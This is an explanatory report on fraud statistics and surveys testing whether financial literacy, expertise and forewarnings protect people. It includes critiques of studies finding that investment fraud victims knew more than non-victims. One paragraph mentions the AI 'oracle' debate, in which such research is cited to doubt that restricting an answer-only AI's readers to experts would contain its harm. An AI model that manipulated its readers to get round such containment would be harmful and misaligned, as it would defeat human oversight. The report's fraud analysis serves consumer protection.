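# How Well Expertise, Financial Literacy and Prior Warnings Protect People from Fraud

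## How a fraud reaches and deceives a person, and what could protect against it

Fraud against individuals means lying to people so that they hand over money or information. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who sought help with scams online, adopts a definition of fraud as knowingly misrepresenting or hiding facts about promised goods, services or benefits for financial gain. It excludes identity theft and malware because the thief doesn't need the victim's cooperation. In a fraud, the victim takes part by believing something false and acting on it.

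That is why people expect knowledge to protect against fraud. Someone who understands investments ought to see through a false one, and someone who has heard of a trick ought to recognise it. Investor education has long been seen as an antidote to fraud, as the *Los Angeles Times* noted in *Baby Boomers a Fraud Target*. Yet some surveys have found that victims knew more than non-victims. In the best known, the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), victims of investment fraud outscored other people on a test of financial knowledge. Other surveys and experiments find that knowledge helps modestly. Following a fraud from the first message to the payment shows how both findings could be true.

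### Three kinds of fraud and what they cost

In an investment fraud, the fraudster sells a false or misrepresented investment. The type that now costs Americans the most uses cryptocurrency. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the FBI's summary of complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how this fraud usually unfolds. A stranger contacts the target by text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app, and soon moves the conversation to a messaging service. There the target often meets a group of supposed industry insiders who give trading advice. The target sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits grow, and may be offered a loan to invest more. When the target tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Some victims later hear from a service that promises to recover the lost money, which is a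 second fraud.

A lottery scam is much simpler. The fraudster offers a fake prize and demands a fee to claim it. For example, a caller might say that someone has won a car from the "National Sweepstakes Bureau" and must pay customs duties before delivery. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives that name as an example of an organization that fraudsters have made up. The FTC's basic advice is that real prizes are free, and a person needs no financial knowledge to apply that rule.

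In an impersonation scam, the caller or writer poses as an official, a company or a relative. For example, a bank customer gets a fake security alert and calls the number in it. Someone claiming to be from the fraud department says the customer's savings will be safe only in a different account, which the fraudster controls. According to the FTC, fake alerts like this begin some of the costliest impersonation scams, because often the only limit on the loss is the money the victim has available. Other impersonation scams ask for small amounts, as in text messages about overdue road tolls. The FTC (2026) partly attributes a 40% rise in reports of government impersonation during 2025 to these messages. Impersonation also overlaps with other categories of fraud, since prize scammers often pose as officials, sometimes from the FTC.

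Americans filed 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to a committee of Congress. That was up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. Investment fraud accounted for $7.9 billion of the 2025 losses, about half. Impersonation scams drew the most reports, over a million, but led to smaller losses of $3.5 billion. The FBI groups lottery scams with sweepstakes and false inheritances, and in 2025 it received 5,623 complaints about them, with losses of $194 million. That is about $34,500 per complaint, compared with about $118,500 for investment fraud. The FBI's complaint center also feeds the FTC's database, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some reports twice.

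Both agencies count only reported fraud, and few victims report it. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Adjusting for unreported fraud, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) gives the agency's range for the true cost to people aged 60 and over as $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion. Because so few victims complain, studies that recruit them from complaint files draw on an unusual minority.

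### Contact, engagement and loss

Not everyone whom a fraudster approaches ends up paying. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Exposed to Scams*, asked what separates the people who do from the people who don't. Some targets never respond, as DeLiema and colleagues point out, while others respond, recognise the deception at some point and break off. Counting the approach itself, a fraud has three stages. At contact, the fraudster approaches the person. At engagement, the person responds. At loss, the person pays or hands over information. The chance that someone becomes a victim in a given period is then the product of three chances:

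P(loss) = P(contact) × P(engagement given contact) × P(loss given engagement)

The formula holds because a person can lose money to a fraudster only after responding, and can respond only after being in contact. It is useful because it separates factors that a count of victims combines. Knowledge may lower one of these factors while something else about knowledgeable people raises another.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose active investors are four times as likely as novices to hear from an investment fraudster, because they sign up for newsletters, attend seminars and leave their details with brokers. Suppose also that both groups respond at the same rate. Once in conversation, the investors are less likely to be deceived, because they know what to ask.

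| Invented figures | Contact | Engagement given contact | Loss given engagement | Loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| Active investors | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.4% |

Knowledge reduces the last factor by 40%, from 0.20 to 0.12, but the investors are still 2.4 times as likely to be victims. With the same exposure (how often fraudsters contact a person) but without their knowledge, 4.0% of them would have lost money.

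Suppose a researcher surveys a town of 1,000 novices and 1,000 active investors. Of the town's 34 victims, 24 (71%) are investors, compared with about half of the people who lost nothing. The researcher would correctly report that victims know more about investing than non-victims, and a reader might wrongly conclude that knowledge doesn't help. If the researcher also asked people whether a fraudster had approached them, the survey would show that, among those approached, only 3% of the investors lost money, compared with 5% of the novices.

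The same 2.4% of investors would also lose money if they heard from fraudsters and responded only as often as novices, but then lost money 48% of the time (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.48 = 2.4%). In that town, knowledge, or something that comes with it, would make investors who responded more likely to lose money. Researchers could not distinguish the two towns with a survey that compares only victims with non-victims.

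Figures for the separate stages are scarce and hard to combine. Consumer Reports' *Testimony on Pennsylvania Informational Hearing on Scams* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 2,158 US adults, in which 46% had encountered a digital scam attempt or cyberattack and one in five of those had lost money. That is about 9% of all adults surveyed. The one-in-five figure combines the chance of engaging with a scam and the chance of then losing money. The 46% is probably too low, since people forget the messages they delete.

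How the fraudster makes contact seems to matter a good deal. Among people in *Exposed to Scams* who met a scam on social media, 91% engaged and 53% lost money, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Who Gets Scammed, Who Doesn't?* (2019). For scams on websites, the shares were 81% and 50%. In both cases, roughly 60% of those who engaged lost money. These rates are far above the one in five from Consumer Reports, perhaps partly because someone reading a scam website has in a sense already begun to respond.

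Some of the most-cited trends don't separate the stages of a fraud. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. They found that the share who said they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. But the questionnaire did not define "victim", and the researchers concede that some respondents may have had a failed attempt in mind, so the doubling could mean more contact, more loss, or both. The FTC's figures for 2024 are a little easier to interpret. The number of reports held steady, while the share of people reporting who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Either fraudsters got better at the later stages or the mix of people who report fraud changed.

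### What a person might know

In this research, "knowledge" means several things, which could act at different stages of a fraud. In a review of earlier work, Chanenson and colleagues list a lack of financial literacy, digital literacy and scam literacy as separate factors that make people more susceptible.

Financial literacy is knowledge of basic financial concepts such as compound interest and diversification, and researchers measure it with a short quiz. One standard question, from the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell, is roughly whether a savings account that starts with $100 and pays 2% interest a year will hold more than $102, exactly $102 or less after five years. The answer is more than $102, since the account will hold about $110. Understanding compound interest could help against some frauds. A promise of 1% a day sounds modest, but anyone who can compound it will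 find that it multiplies the money nearly 38-fold in a year, which no honest fund does. But knowing these concepts doesn't help a person tell whether a caller is really from their bank.

Most surveys measure education by years of schooling or highest degree, which are easy to ask about. Education is a poor stand-in for knowledge because it is correlated with income, so an educated person may also have more money to steal. Expertise is narrower, meaning trained or professional knowledge of the field the deception concerns. A cardiologist has expertise when the lie is about a heart drug, but not when it is about bonds.

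Research on fraud and expertise has also entered a debate about artificial intelligence. In that debate, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, so it can do harm only through the people who read its answers. The surveys of well-informed fraud victims have been cited as a reason to doubt that letting only experts read the answers would be an effective precaution.

Scam awareness is knowing that particular scams exist and how they work. It can protect people earlier than financial literacy can, since a person who has heard of the toll message may delete it before having to make any judgement about money. One way to raise awareness is a forewarning, which is a warning that arrives before the scam or persuasion attempt. In practice, awareness and literacy tend to go together. ThinkAdvisor reported in *Financial Literacy Key to Spotting Fraud* (2026) that when the FINRA Investor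 Education Foundation (formerly the NASD foundation) asked people about types of fraud, those with higher financial literacy were more likely to mention nearly every type. A study that measures only one of the two may therefore credit it with protection that came from the other.

Persuasion knowledge is the ability to recognise and resist the techniques a persuader uses, whatever the subject. The case for treating it separately rests largely on recordings of fraudulent sales calls. US law enforcement agencies had taken over the telephone lines of elderly fraud victims and taped incoming calls, and researchers for the NASD Investor Education Foundation coded 128 transcripts of the pitches. They counted 1,103 uses of thirteen tactics, or between eight and nine per pitch. The most common was offering the prospect of riches (248 uses), followed by making the offer seem scarce (168) and claiming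 to represent a legitimate business (121). A quiz on compound interest doesn't test whether people can recognise these tactics, and the researchers recommended that financial education also teach people to spot and resist them. They also noted that honest salespeople use the same tactics. Recognising one is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and persuasion knowledge has to include the resolve to stop and check.

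People who suspect a scam can still go along with it. Chanenson and colleagues read 405 Reddit posts about twelve types of scam and found that fraudsters exploited people's fear, guilt, goodness, trust, hope and desire to belong. The study's title describes someone who sensed that something was wrong but was desperate for a job. More information about scams might not have helped that person much.

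Finally, confidence is what people believe about their own knowledge or their ability to detect fraud, and people who know little can still be confident. Overconfidence means rating oneself higher than one's test results justify, so measuring it requires both a self-rating and a test. Confidence might raise the chance of engagement, if people who feel sure they can spot a fraud are more willing to listen to a stranger. In the invented example, if investors responded to 42% of approaches and novices to 25%, the investors' chance of losing money once contacted would be 0.42 × 0.12, or 5.0%. This is the same as the novices' chance, so the higher response rate would cancel the whole benefit of the investors' knowledge at the last stage.

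## Surveys in which investment fraud victims knew more than non-victims

In 2004 the NASD Investor Education Foundation funded a study of why older Americans lose money to fraud. The social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis led it with three colleagues and Doug Shadel of AARP, an advocacy organisation for older people that also sponsored the later victim surveys. When the team quizzed 315 people by telephone, the victims of investment fraud scored highest. The team had expected them to know less about investing than other people. Two focus groups and 21 interviews had seemed to confirm this, since the non-victims sounded better informed and some victims called themselves "financially clueless". In the Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006), the team called the quiz result the most surprising finding of the study.

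Twelve years later, DeLiema (2018) still gave the result as the example that goes against the usual assumption about financial literacy.

### The 2006 quiz

Law enforcement agencies supplied the victims' names through a call center that counsels fraud victims. Of the 165 victims who took part, 71 had lost money to investment fraud and 94 to lottery scams. The team confirmed that each had lost at least $1,000, and some had lost over $1 million. Checking the losses was worthwhile because only 20% to 60% of these known victims, depending on how interviewers worded the question, said they had fallen for a fraud. The comparison group was 150 randomly chosen non-victims over the age of 45.

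Victims of investment fraud have all tried to invest, whereas many people in a random sample have never bought a share. To allow for this, the team selected 73 "likely active investors" from the non-victims. Each met at least two of five conditions: a college degree, an income above $75,000, a retirement plan beyond Social Security, advice from a financial planner before investing, and advice from a stockbroker before investing.

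| Question (correct answer) | Non-victims | Likely active investors | Investment victims | Lottery victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interest rate matters most when comparing credit cards (true) | 49% | 38% | 49% | 51% |
| What pays most over 40 years? (stocks) | 33% | 45% | 58% | 13% |
| Compound interest pays interest on interest (true) | 61% | 75% | 73% | 60% |
| What does diversifying do to the risk of loss? (lowers it) | 29% | 38% | 34% | 10% |
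| Mutual funds guarantee a rate of return (false) | 39% | 55% | 73% | 31% |
| A no-load fund has no sales charges or other fees (false) | 21% | 23% | 45% | 37% |
| What happens to bond prices when interest rates rise? (they fall) | 27% | 36% | 54% | 6% |
| What matters most in choosing a loan? (the interest rate) | 69% | 75% | 76% | 45% |
| **All eight questions** | **41.00%** | **48.29%** | **57.75%** | **31.53%** |

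Investment fraud victims answered an average of 4.6 out of eight questions correctly, compared with 3.3 for non-victims, 3.9 for likely active investors and 2.5 for lottery fraud victims.

The likely active investors did slightly better than the investment victims on compound interest and diversification, the standard examples of basic financial literacy. About three quarters of the victims' overall lead over these investors came from the two questions on mutual funds and the one on bond prices. People tend to learn about these by buying funds and bonds, or by listening to people who sell them. So the victims may have had more experience of the markets without understanding the basics any better.

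### Weaknesses of the comparison

The researchers overstated how much better the victims scored. They wrote that victims outscored non-victims by almost 27 percentage points and likely active investors by almost 20, but the scores in their table differ by about 17 and 9 points. The table is right, because their significance tests use differences of 1.34 and 0.76 questions out of eight, which match those in the table.

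The nine-point lead over the likely active investors matters more than the 17-point lead because it comes from the fairer comparison, but it is also less certain. Its p-value was .059, meaning that if the two groups really knew the same amount, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The team described the difference as significant, although researchers conventionally require less than 5%. Missing that threshold so narrowly is a minor problem. A bigger one is that the "likely active investor" category is loose enough to include a graduate with a good pension plan who has never bought a share.

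The victims were also not a random sample. Their names came from law enforcement, and few victims complain to anyone. If well-informed victims are more likely to complain, or if the agencies concentrated on large schemes that took money from wealthy people, the surveyed victims would be more knowledgeable than victims in general. But the lottery victims' names came through the same call center and they scored lowest, so any bias in the lists didn't raise every victim's score.

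Non-victims refused the survey more often (78.1%) than investment victims (50.2%) or lottery victims (58.8%). The team reasonably took this as further evidence that victims are more willing to listen to strangers on the telephone. But it also means that the non-victims in the study were the minority who would answer a stranger's questions about money. If cautious, well-informed people were the most likely to refuse, the non-victims' average score is too low and the victims' lead is too large. The bias could also run the other way if people who knew little about finance were too embarrassed to take a quiz about it.

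Finally, the victims took the quiz after losing their money. Some may have read up on investing as a result, or learned the vocabulary from the fraudster. The call center that supplied their names exists partly to educate victims. Their scores therefore show what they knew in 2006, which could be more than they knew when they paid.

Together, these problems could explain the victims' lead over the likely active investors. They are less likely to explain the whole 17-point lead over non-victims in general, or to hide a large deficit in the victims' knowledge.

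### Investment victims and lottery victims

The victims of the two frauds differed from non-victims in opposite directions.

| | Non-victims | Investment victims | Lottery victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 37% | 69% | 24% |
| Income below $30,000 | 44% | 26% | 62% |
| Married or living as married | 45% | 69% | 31% |
| Living alone | 41% | 28% | 57% |

Investment victims were also more often men. Lottery victims were older, and 35% of them had recently lost a spouse or partner, compared with 9% of non-victims.

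If the team had treated all 165 victims as one group, the victims' average quiz score would have been about 42.8%, against 41.0% for non-victims, and the team would have concluded that financial knowledge is unrelated to fraud. Any survey that asks about fraud in general has this problem, because its result depends on the mix of frauds its respondents encountered.

Shadel and Karla Pak, another member of the team, later re-analysed the survey in their joint doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (2007). They compared 80 victims of each kind with 160 other people, and the overall scores were similar to those in the first analysis: 56.25% for investment victims, 42.27% for the general population and 31.25% for lottery victims. Lottery victims did much better on questions about credit than on questions about investing. On the credit card question, 60% of them were right, compared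 with 47.5% of the general population. Lottery victims used credit heavily, and Shadel and Pak suggest that people learn about the parts of finance they take part in. By the same reasoning, investment victims would know about funds and bonds because they buy them. Their high scores would then reflect how much they invest, and investing a lot gives fraudsters more opportunities.

### How fraudsters chose and pitched to their targets

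The recorded sales calls suggest another reason investment victims are unusually knowledgeable, since fraudsters sought out knowledgeable people. Callers used between eight and nine persuasion tactics per pitch on average. In a slightly revised count, Shadel and Pak found 13.1 tactics in the average investment pitch and 6.3 in the average lottery pitch. Investment callers put the most effort into seeming legitimate. Claims such as a partnership with Microsoft or coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* made up 26% of their tactics, compared with 11% in lottery pitches. Lottery callers relied mainly on the prize itself (31%). Neither group used threats, which were the main tactic of callers selling fake protection against identity theft.

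Investment callers also asked questions that would screen out novices. They asked what the person had invested in before, how much money was available, and whether the person was an accredited investor, which in US law means someone with enough income or wealth to buy certain unregistered securities. Lottery callers asked more about personal matters, such as whether the person had family at home or went to church. One fraudster told the Consumer Fraud Research Group that he began each call to a particular woman with 15 minutes of prayer, because he had learned that she left every decision to God.

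In some fraud operations, one caller collected details about a potential victim on a form and a second caller used them to make the pitch. Shadel and Pak read forms that police had seized, with notes in the margins about who had health problems and who seemed to be hiding money. If investment fraudsters pursue only people with savings and some experience of investing, their victims will be richer and better informed than average, even if knowledge protects some of the people they call.

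The recordings can't show how common such screening is. Investigators had taken over the phone lines of people who had already lost money repeatedly, so the callers were working from lists of known victims. Because investigators answered the calls, nobody on the tapes was actually deceived, and the counts show which tactics fraudsters preferred but not whether they worked.

In the team's survey, a larger share of investment victims than of likely active investors had gone to a free investment seminar, or read material from sales agents they didn't know, before making an investment. A larger share also said that they relied on their own experience and knowledge. The team offered three explanations for the quiz scores: that victims failed to apply what they knew, that fraudsters flattered them as experts, or that they couldn't recognise sales tactics. All three concern what happens once the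 victim is listening, and they leave out the possibility that knowledgeable people hear from more fraudsters.

### A second survey, limited to people who had invested

Shadel and Pak ran a better-matched survey in Washington State in February 2007, in which the non-victims were all investors too. The 125 victims had lost money in one of two investment schemes, which together took $200 million between 1999 and 2004. Interviewers found the 258 non-victims by dialling random numbers and screening out anyone who was under 40, had never invested, or said that someone had misled or defrauded them over an investment.

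The victims answered 56.33% of six questions correctly and the non-victims 50.83% (p = .052). The victims were ahead on every question, but on no single question was the difference statistically significant. Shadel and Pak count this as a replication, and in direction it is. But the gap was only a third as big as before. Using their re-analysis of the 2006 survey, one can compare the six questions that both surveys asked:

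| Six shared questions | Non-victims | Investment victims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, general population | 36% | 54% | 17 points |
| 2007, people who had invested | 51% | 56% | 5 points |

The victims scored about the same both times. Nearly all the change came from the non-victims, who did far better once the sample left out people who had never invested. This would be expected if most of the original gap was between investors and everyone else. The change may also have arisen because Washington's population is better educated than the country's as a whole, or because interviewers asked the question about no-load funds in a different form. The Washington victims were also no better educated than the non-victims (43% and 47% had degrees), and Shadel and Pak found no significant difference in income.

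The victims did worse on one question outside the quiz. Shadel and Pak asked which of several agencies insures people against stock market losses, and 40% of non-victims knew that none does, compared with 28% of victims. Knowing this is probably more useful to someone listening to a pitch about a "fully secured" investment than knowing what happens to bond prices.

They also read out sales lines and asked how interested each would make the listener. Four were warning signs of fraud, such as a promised return of at least 50% a year. Non-victims rejected an average of 3.05 of the four, and victims 2.66. Shadel and Pak took this as preliminary evidence that victims have less persuasion knowledge. But the victims were also more interested in harmless lines, such as a broker's statement that he was registered, and rejected 1.29 of these compared with 1.68 for non-victims. The victims may have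 been keener to hear about investments of any kind, which would make them more likely to respond to a fraudster whether or not they were worse at telling a fraudulent pitch from an honest one.

### The AARP survey of 2010

A larger survey for AARP, conducted between May and August 2010, confirmed that investment and lottery victims differ demographically. Interviewers spoke to 723 victims of various frauds and 1,509 members of the general population. Investment victims were again more likely than the general population to be male, married, college-educated and earning at least $50,000. Lottery victims were again more likely to be single and less likely to have a college education or earn that much.

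The knowledge questions in this survey covered consumer protection law, so they didn't retest the 2006 quiz result. Victims as a whole knew less about it than the general population. Gerace (2011) reported in *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* that the general population scored 6.4 on a scale of 1 to 10, lottery victims 5.9, and victims of prescription drug fraud or identity theft 5.6.

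The survey also measured exposure more directly. Among victims aged 50 and over, 65% had put themselves in two or more kinds of sales situation, compared with 52% of the general population. These situations included presentations with a free meal and prize draws that asked for their name. The victims were also less likely to have joined the national Do Not Call list. These differences are moderate, and the count of sales situations doesn't separate honest sellers from fraudulent ones.

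### How much exposure explains

The best evidence on exposure comes from a survey designed to compare victims of investment fraud with other investors. DeLiema, Shadel and Pak (2020) reported on it in *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud*. In 2016, interviewers telephoned 214 known victims and 813 investors found by random dialling. According to AARP, 58% of the victims received at least one investment sales call a month, compared with 32% of the other investors. The victims also made investment decisions more often, with 42% making five or more a year, compared with 11% of the other investors.

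These differences imply that an investor who gets monthly sales calls has about three times the odds of being a victim, and one who makes five or more investment decisions a year has about six times the odds. In the formula that splits a fraud into contact, engagement and loss, both factors fall mainly under contact. Sales calls are a rough measure of how often fraudsters reach an investor, and each decision could include a fake investment among the options.

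But some of the exposure may result from the fraud. Fraudsters buy and sell the names of people who have paid, and one whom Shadel and Pak interviewed called people who had just lost money "the hottest leads". Victims would therefore get more calls after the loss than before it. This objection applies less to the number of investment decisions, though a victim who bought several fake investments from the same seller might have counted each one.

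In the AARP survey, victims were also more likely to agree that the most profitable returns are often found in investments that the government doesn't regulate (48%, compared with 30% of other investors). A person who believes this has a reason to stay on the line when a stranger offers an unregulated investment, so contact is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, Shadel told AARP that even someone with all the risk factors wouldn't necessarily lose money.

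Exposure can explain the quiz scores only if knowledgeable investors are also more active. Rand, McCrae and Martin (2025), in *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims*, found this pattern in a 2018 survey of people who held investments outside their retirement accounts. They sorted 1,989 respondents by quiz score and self-rated knowledge. Of these, 1,093 had high knowledge, 490 were overconfident (a low score but a high self-rating) and 406 were low on both. The high-knowledge investors traded most often and were the most likely to keep more than half their money in stocks, although Rand and colleagues had expected them to be cautious. Earlier research had found both habits among fraud victims.

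Rand and colleagues concluded that knowledgeable investors are at greater risk of fraud, which goes further than their data allow. They compared investors' habits with those of known victims and did not measure whether anyone had lost money to a fraudster. They also point out that a well-informed person might hold stocks because stocks have historically paid more. Their study does show a link between knowledge and activity.

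A rough calculation shows how much of the victims' lead this link could produce. Suppose that victims and other investors who are equally active know the same amount. Victims as a group would then score higher only because more of them are active. Using the 2016 figures for people who make five or more decisions a year, the gap would be:

Gap in average score = (0.42 − 0.11) × (frequent investors' score − infrequent investors' score)

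To produce the 5.5-point gap in the Washington survey, frequent investors would have to outscore infrequent ones by about 18 points, or roughly one extra question out of six, which seems plausible. To produce the victims' nine-point lead over likely active investors in 2006, frequent investors would have to outscore infrequent ones by about 31 points. That is hard to believe, because it is more than the entire difference between investment victims and lottery victims on the same quiz. However, many of the "likely active investors" may not have been active at all. In that case, victims were more active relative to this group than the 2016 figures suggest, and the required difference in scores would be smaller.

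The calculation also assumes that knowledge doesn't affect the risk of being defrauded among equally active people. If knowledge does protect people, knowledgeable investors must meet or respond to even more fraudsters to be so common among the victims.

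## How far financial knowledge lowers the chance of losing money

The surveys that found well-informed victims started with people who had lost money and then looked for others to compare them with. A survey of a whole population lets researchers compare the share of well-informed people who lost money with the share of poorly informed people who did.

The most recent American results link financial knowledge to a lower risk of fraud. They come from the 2024 round of the National Financial Capability Study, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation's survey of US adults. Ibrushi, Palacios Diaz and Wang (2026), in *Financial literacy and fraud vulnerability in digital finance*, found that people with higher financial literacy were significantly less likely to have experienced fraud and more aware of attempted scams. The protection was strongest among the most literate people and among cryptocurrency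 investors, who are natural targets for fake trading platforms. *AI for Financial Advice, Fraud Loss, and the Moderating Effect of Financial Knowledge Miscalibration* (2026) looked instead at losing money to fraud, and found that people who knew more had lower odds of a loss. The two papers show that the result doesn't depend on one way of defining the outcome, but they aren't independent replications because they analyse the same survey.

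Results from other surveys are mixed. *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)*, which analyses Spanish data, includes a table of earlier research. Five of the surveys in it are:

| Survey | People | What counted as victimisation | People with more financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2020 | 2,036 | Accepting a scam investment, giving out financial details, or losing money to hackers | Less often victims |
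| China, 2015 | 20,433 | Losing money to fraud | More often victims |
| China, 2014 | 3,617 | Investing because someone promised 50% a year | No clear difference |
| Japan, 2017 | 1,226 | Being the victim of a financial scam in the past three years | No clear difference |
| United States, 2010 | 731 | Being a victim of financial fraud | No clear difference |

A finding of "no clear difference" is weak evidence when a survey contains few victims, and only 37 people in the Japanese sample, about 3%, had been victims. The 2015 Chinese survey is harder to dismiss. Fan and Yu analysed it and found that people with more financial knowledge were more likely both to encounter fraud and to lose money to it. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between countries, but much of it probably comes from differences in what researchers count as fraud.

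### Counting victims

The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013) shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. In an online survey of 2,364 Americans aged 40 and over in autumn 2012, 4% said, when asked directly, that they had at some point put money into a fraudulent investment, and 2% weren't sure. The survey also described eleven kinds of offer that are often fraudulent, such as foreign lotteries, penny stocks and investment seminars with a free lunch, without calling any of them fraud. Of the same respondents, 11% said they had lost a substantial amount of money on at least one.

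The FINRA Foundation concluded that the direct question misses over 60% of victims. That figure may be a little too high, because 3% of the respondents had lost money on penny stocks, which can collapse without anyone having lied about them. Still, naming particular frauds seems to raise the count in other surveys too. The Akron Legal News reported that in an October 2023 online survey that asked about eight types of fraud and drew 3,087 responses, 19% said they had been victims within the past year. In the Health and Retirement Study, which didn't define "victim", about 10% of older Americans reported fraud over five years.

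Undercounting wouldn't bias a comparison if well-informed and poorly informed victims admitted to fraud equally often. But a survey measures two things multiplied together:

Reported rate = true rate × share of victims who call it fraud

In a hypothetical population, 10% of people with low financial literacy and 6% of people with high literacy lose money to fraud. If 30% of victims in the first group and 50% in the second realise that it was fraud, 3% of each group will report a fraud. The data will then show no difference between the groups, even though the highly literate are 40% less likely to lose money. If both groups lost money at the same rate, the highly literate would report more fraud, and knowledge would appear to make people more vulnerable.

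Embarrassment could have the opposite effect, since people who pride themselves on their knowledge may be less willing to admit a mistake. In the 2013 survey, 46 people acknowledged a fraud but hadn't reported it to anyone, and 27% of them gave embarrassment as a reason.

In the 2024 data, Ibrushi and colleagues found that more financially literate people were more aware of attempted scams, so they are probably also better at recognising a fraud that succeeded. That should have led them to report more fraud, yet they reported less. Unless embarrassment kept many of them quiet, the true protection is probably at least as large as it appears in the survey.

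### When someone else uses a person's account

Researchers often cite *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection* (Engels, Kumar and Philip, 2019) as evidence that financial knowledge protects people from fraud. It uses 5,698 responses to a 2016 survey by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. One question was whether anyone had used, or tried to use, one of the respondent's accounts without permission in the past five years. About 26% said yes. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a nine-question financial knowledge quiz were 3 percentage points more likely to say yes. Engels and colleagues treated "yes" as a sign that the person had detected a fraud, and concluded that financial knowledge helps people detect it.

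The same answers could support the opposite conclusion, because someone who has suffered a fraud also says yes. Treating "yes" as a sign of detection means assuming that thieves target everyone about equally, so that many of the people who said no had failed to notice. Engels and colleagues state this assumption and defend it by pointing to large data breaches, which expose people of every kind. But in their own survey, 57% of people who held all eight types of traditional financial product said yes, compared with 15% of those who held none. This gap counts against the assumption, because more accounts give a thief more to misuse. The 3-point difference remained after the researchers allowed for the number of products, though that number doesn't show how often someone pays online or how much money the accounts hold.

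Another of their results doesn't fit well with the reading that "yes" meant detection. People who said they checked their statements, bills and receipts for errors were no more likely to say yes, even though most people would find an unauthorised payment by checking a statement. Engels and colleagues take this to mean that good money management isn't enough to spot a sophisticated fraud.

They also tried to isolate the effect of knowledge by comparing respondents according to whether the parent who raised them had attended graduate school. Parents with graduate schooling tend to pass on financial knowledge. If they affect their children's answers about fraud in no other way, any difference in those answers must come from that knowledge. This method gave an estimate about five times as large, but with a p-value of .07. The assumption is also doubtful, because the children of these parents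 may inherit money and open more accounts.

The Spanish researchers used a very similar question but interpreted the answers the opposite way. They asked whether anyone had used the respondent's account or card number to make an unauthorised payment in the past two years, and counted "yes" as victimisation. Of 6,207 people, 2.28% said yes. Answering one more question correctly on a four-question quiz made almost no difference (coefficient 0.006, standard error 0.039). Given that margin of error, each extra correct answer might lower a typical person's risk by up to about 15% or raise it by up to about 20%, so the study doesn't rule out modest protection.

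Both questions are mainly about identity theft rather than deception, so these two studies provide little evidence about whether knowledge helps someone who is being lied to.

A second, more useful question in the Spanish survey asked whether people had received a fraudulent email seeking information about their finances in the past two years. For a typical respondent, one more correct answer on the quiz raised the chance of a "yes" from about 7.7% to about 9.4%. The paper's conclusion at one point reverses this result, but its table is clear. The researchers called this outcome exposure and had predicted no link with knowledge, because fraudsters can't see people's quiz scores. But most people with an email account must have received such a message in two years, so a figure under 8% probably reflects how many recognised one. The researchers suggest that people with less knowledge may not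 identify these emails. If so, knowledgeable people report more exposure partly because they notice more fraud.

### Why graduates can lose more and financially literate people less

People with more education tend to be more financially literate, but education and financial literacy can have opposite relationships with fraud. In the 2013 survey, people with more schooling had lost money more often. The first three columns below are the FINRA Foundation's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

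| Education | Received an offer | Engaged | Lost money | Engaged, of those who received an offer | Lost money, of those who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 76% | 29% | 7% | 38% | 24% |
| Some college | 86% | 42% | 12% | 49% | 29% |
| College degree | 90% | 44% | 14% | 49% | 32% |
| Postgraduate | 91% | 54% | 17% | 59% | 31% |

People with postgraduate education were 2.4 times as likely to have lost money as people with a high school education. They were 1.2 times as likely to have received an offer, 1.6 times as likely to engage once they had, and 1.3 times as likely to lose money once engaged. The difference in engagement seems to matter most, but some of it probably reflects more frequent invitations rather than greater willingness to engage. The researchers counted attending a free lunch seminar as engagement, and 32% of all respondents had attended one, while no other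 kind of offer had drawn in more than 5%. Seminar organisers have good reason to invite people with savings, and the researchers recorded only whether a person had received each kind of offer, not how often.

The pattern is similar for income. Among people earning under $25,000, 8% had lost money, compared with 14% of those earning $100,000 or more. But once people had engaged, the chance of a loss was almost the same in both groups, at 28% and 29%. Richer people seem to have lost money more often because they received and took up more offers, not because they were easier to deceive once they had engaged.

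Separating the effect of education from that of financial literacy requires a sample of people who have all encountered a scam and taken a financial literacy quiz. Users of the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker website meet the first requirement, because people report scams there whether or not they lost money. *Exposed to Scams* (2019) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and Canadians who had used the site. Nearly half hadn't engaged with the fraudster, and nearly a quarter had lost money, according to the FINRA Foundation's *New Fraud Research*. People with low financial literacy were more likely to lose money. Differences in exposure to fraudsters can't explain this, since everyone in the sample had been contacted by one.

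*Does One Size Fit All* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) divided responses from what appears to be the same survey by type of scam. Of 1,375 people, 719 had responded to the fraudster and 307 had lost money, with a median loss of $650. Opportunity scams promise something good, such as a prize, a job or an investment return. Threat scams demand payment to avoid something bad, such as an arrest. In purchase scams, the fraudster sells goods or services that don't exist or aren't as described.

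| | Opportunity scams | Threat scams | Purchase scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some college or a degree | More likely to lose money | No clear link | No clear link |
| Higher income | More likely to lose money | No clear link | No clear link |
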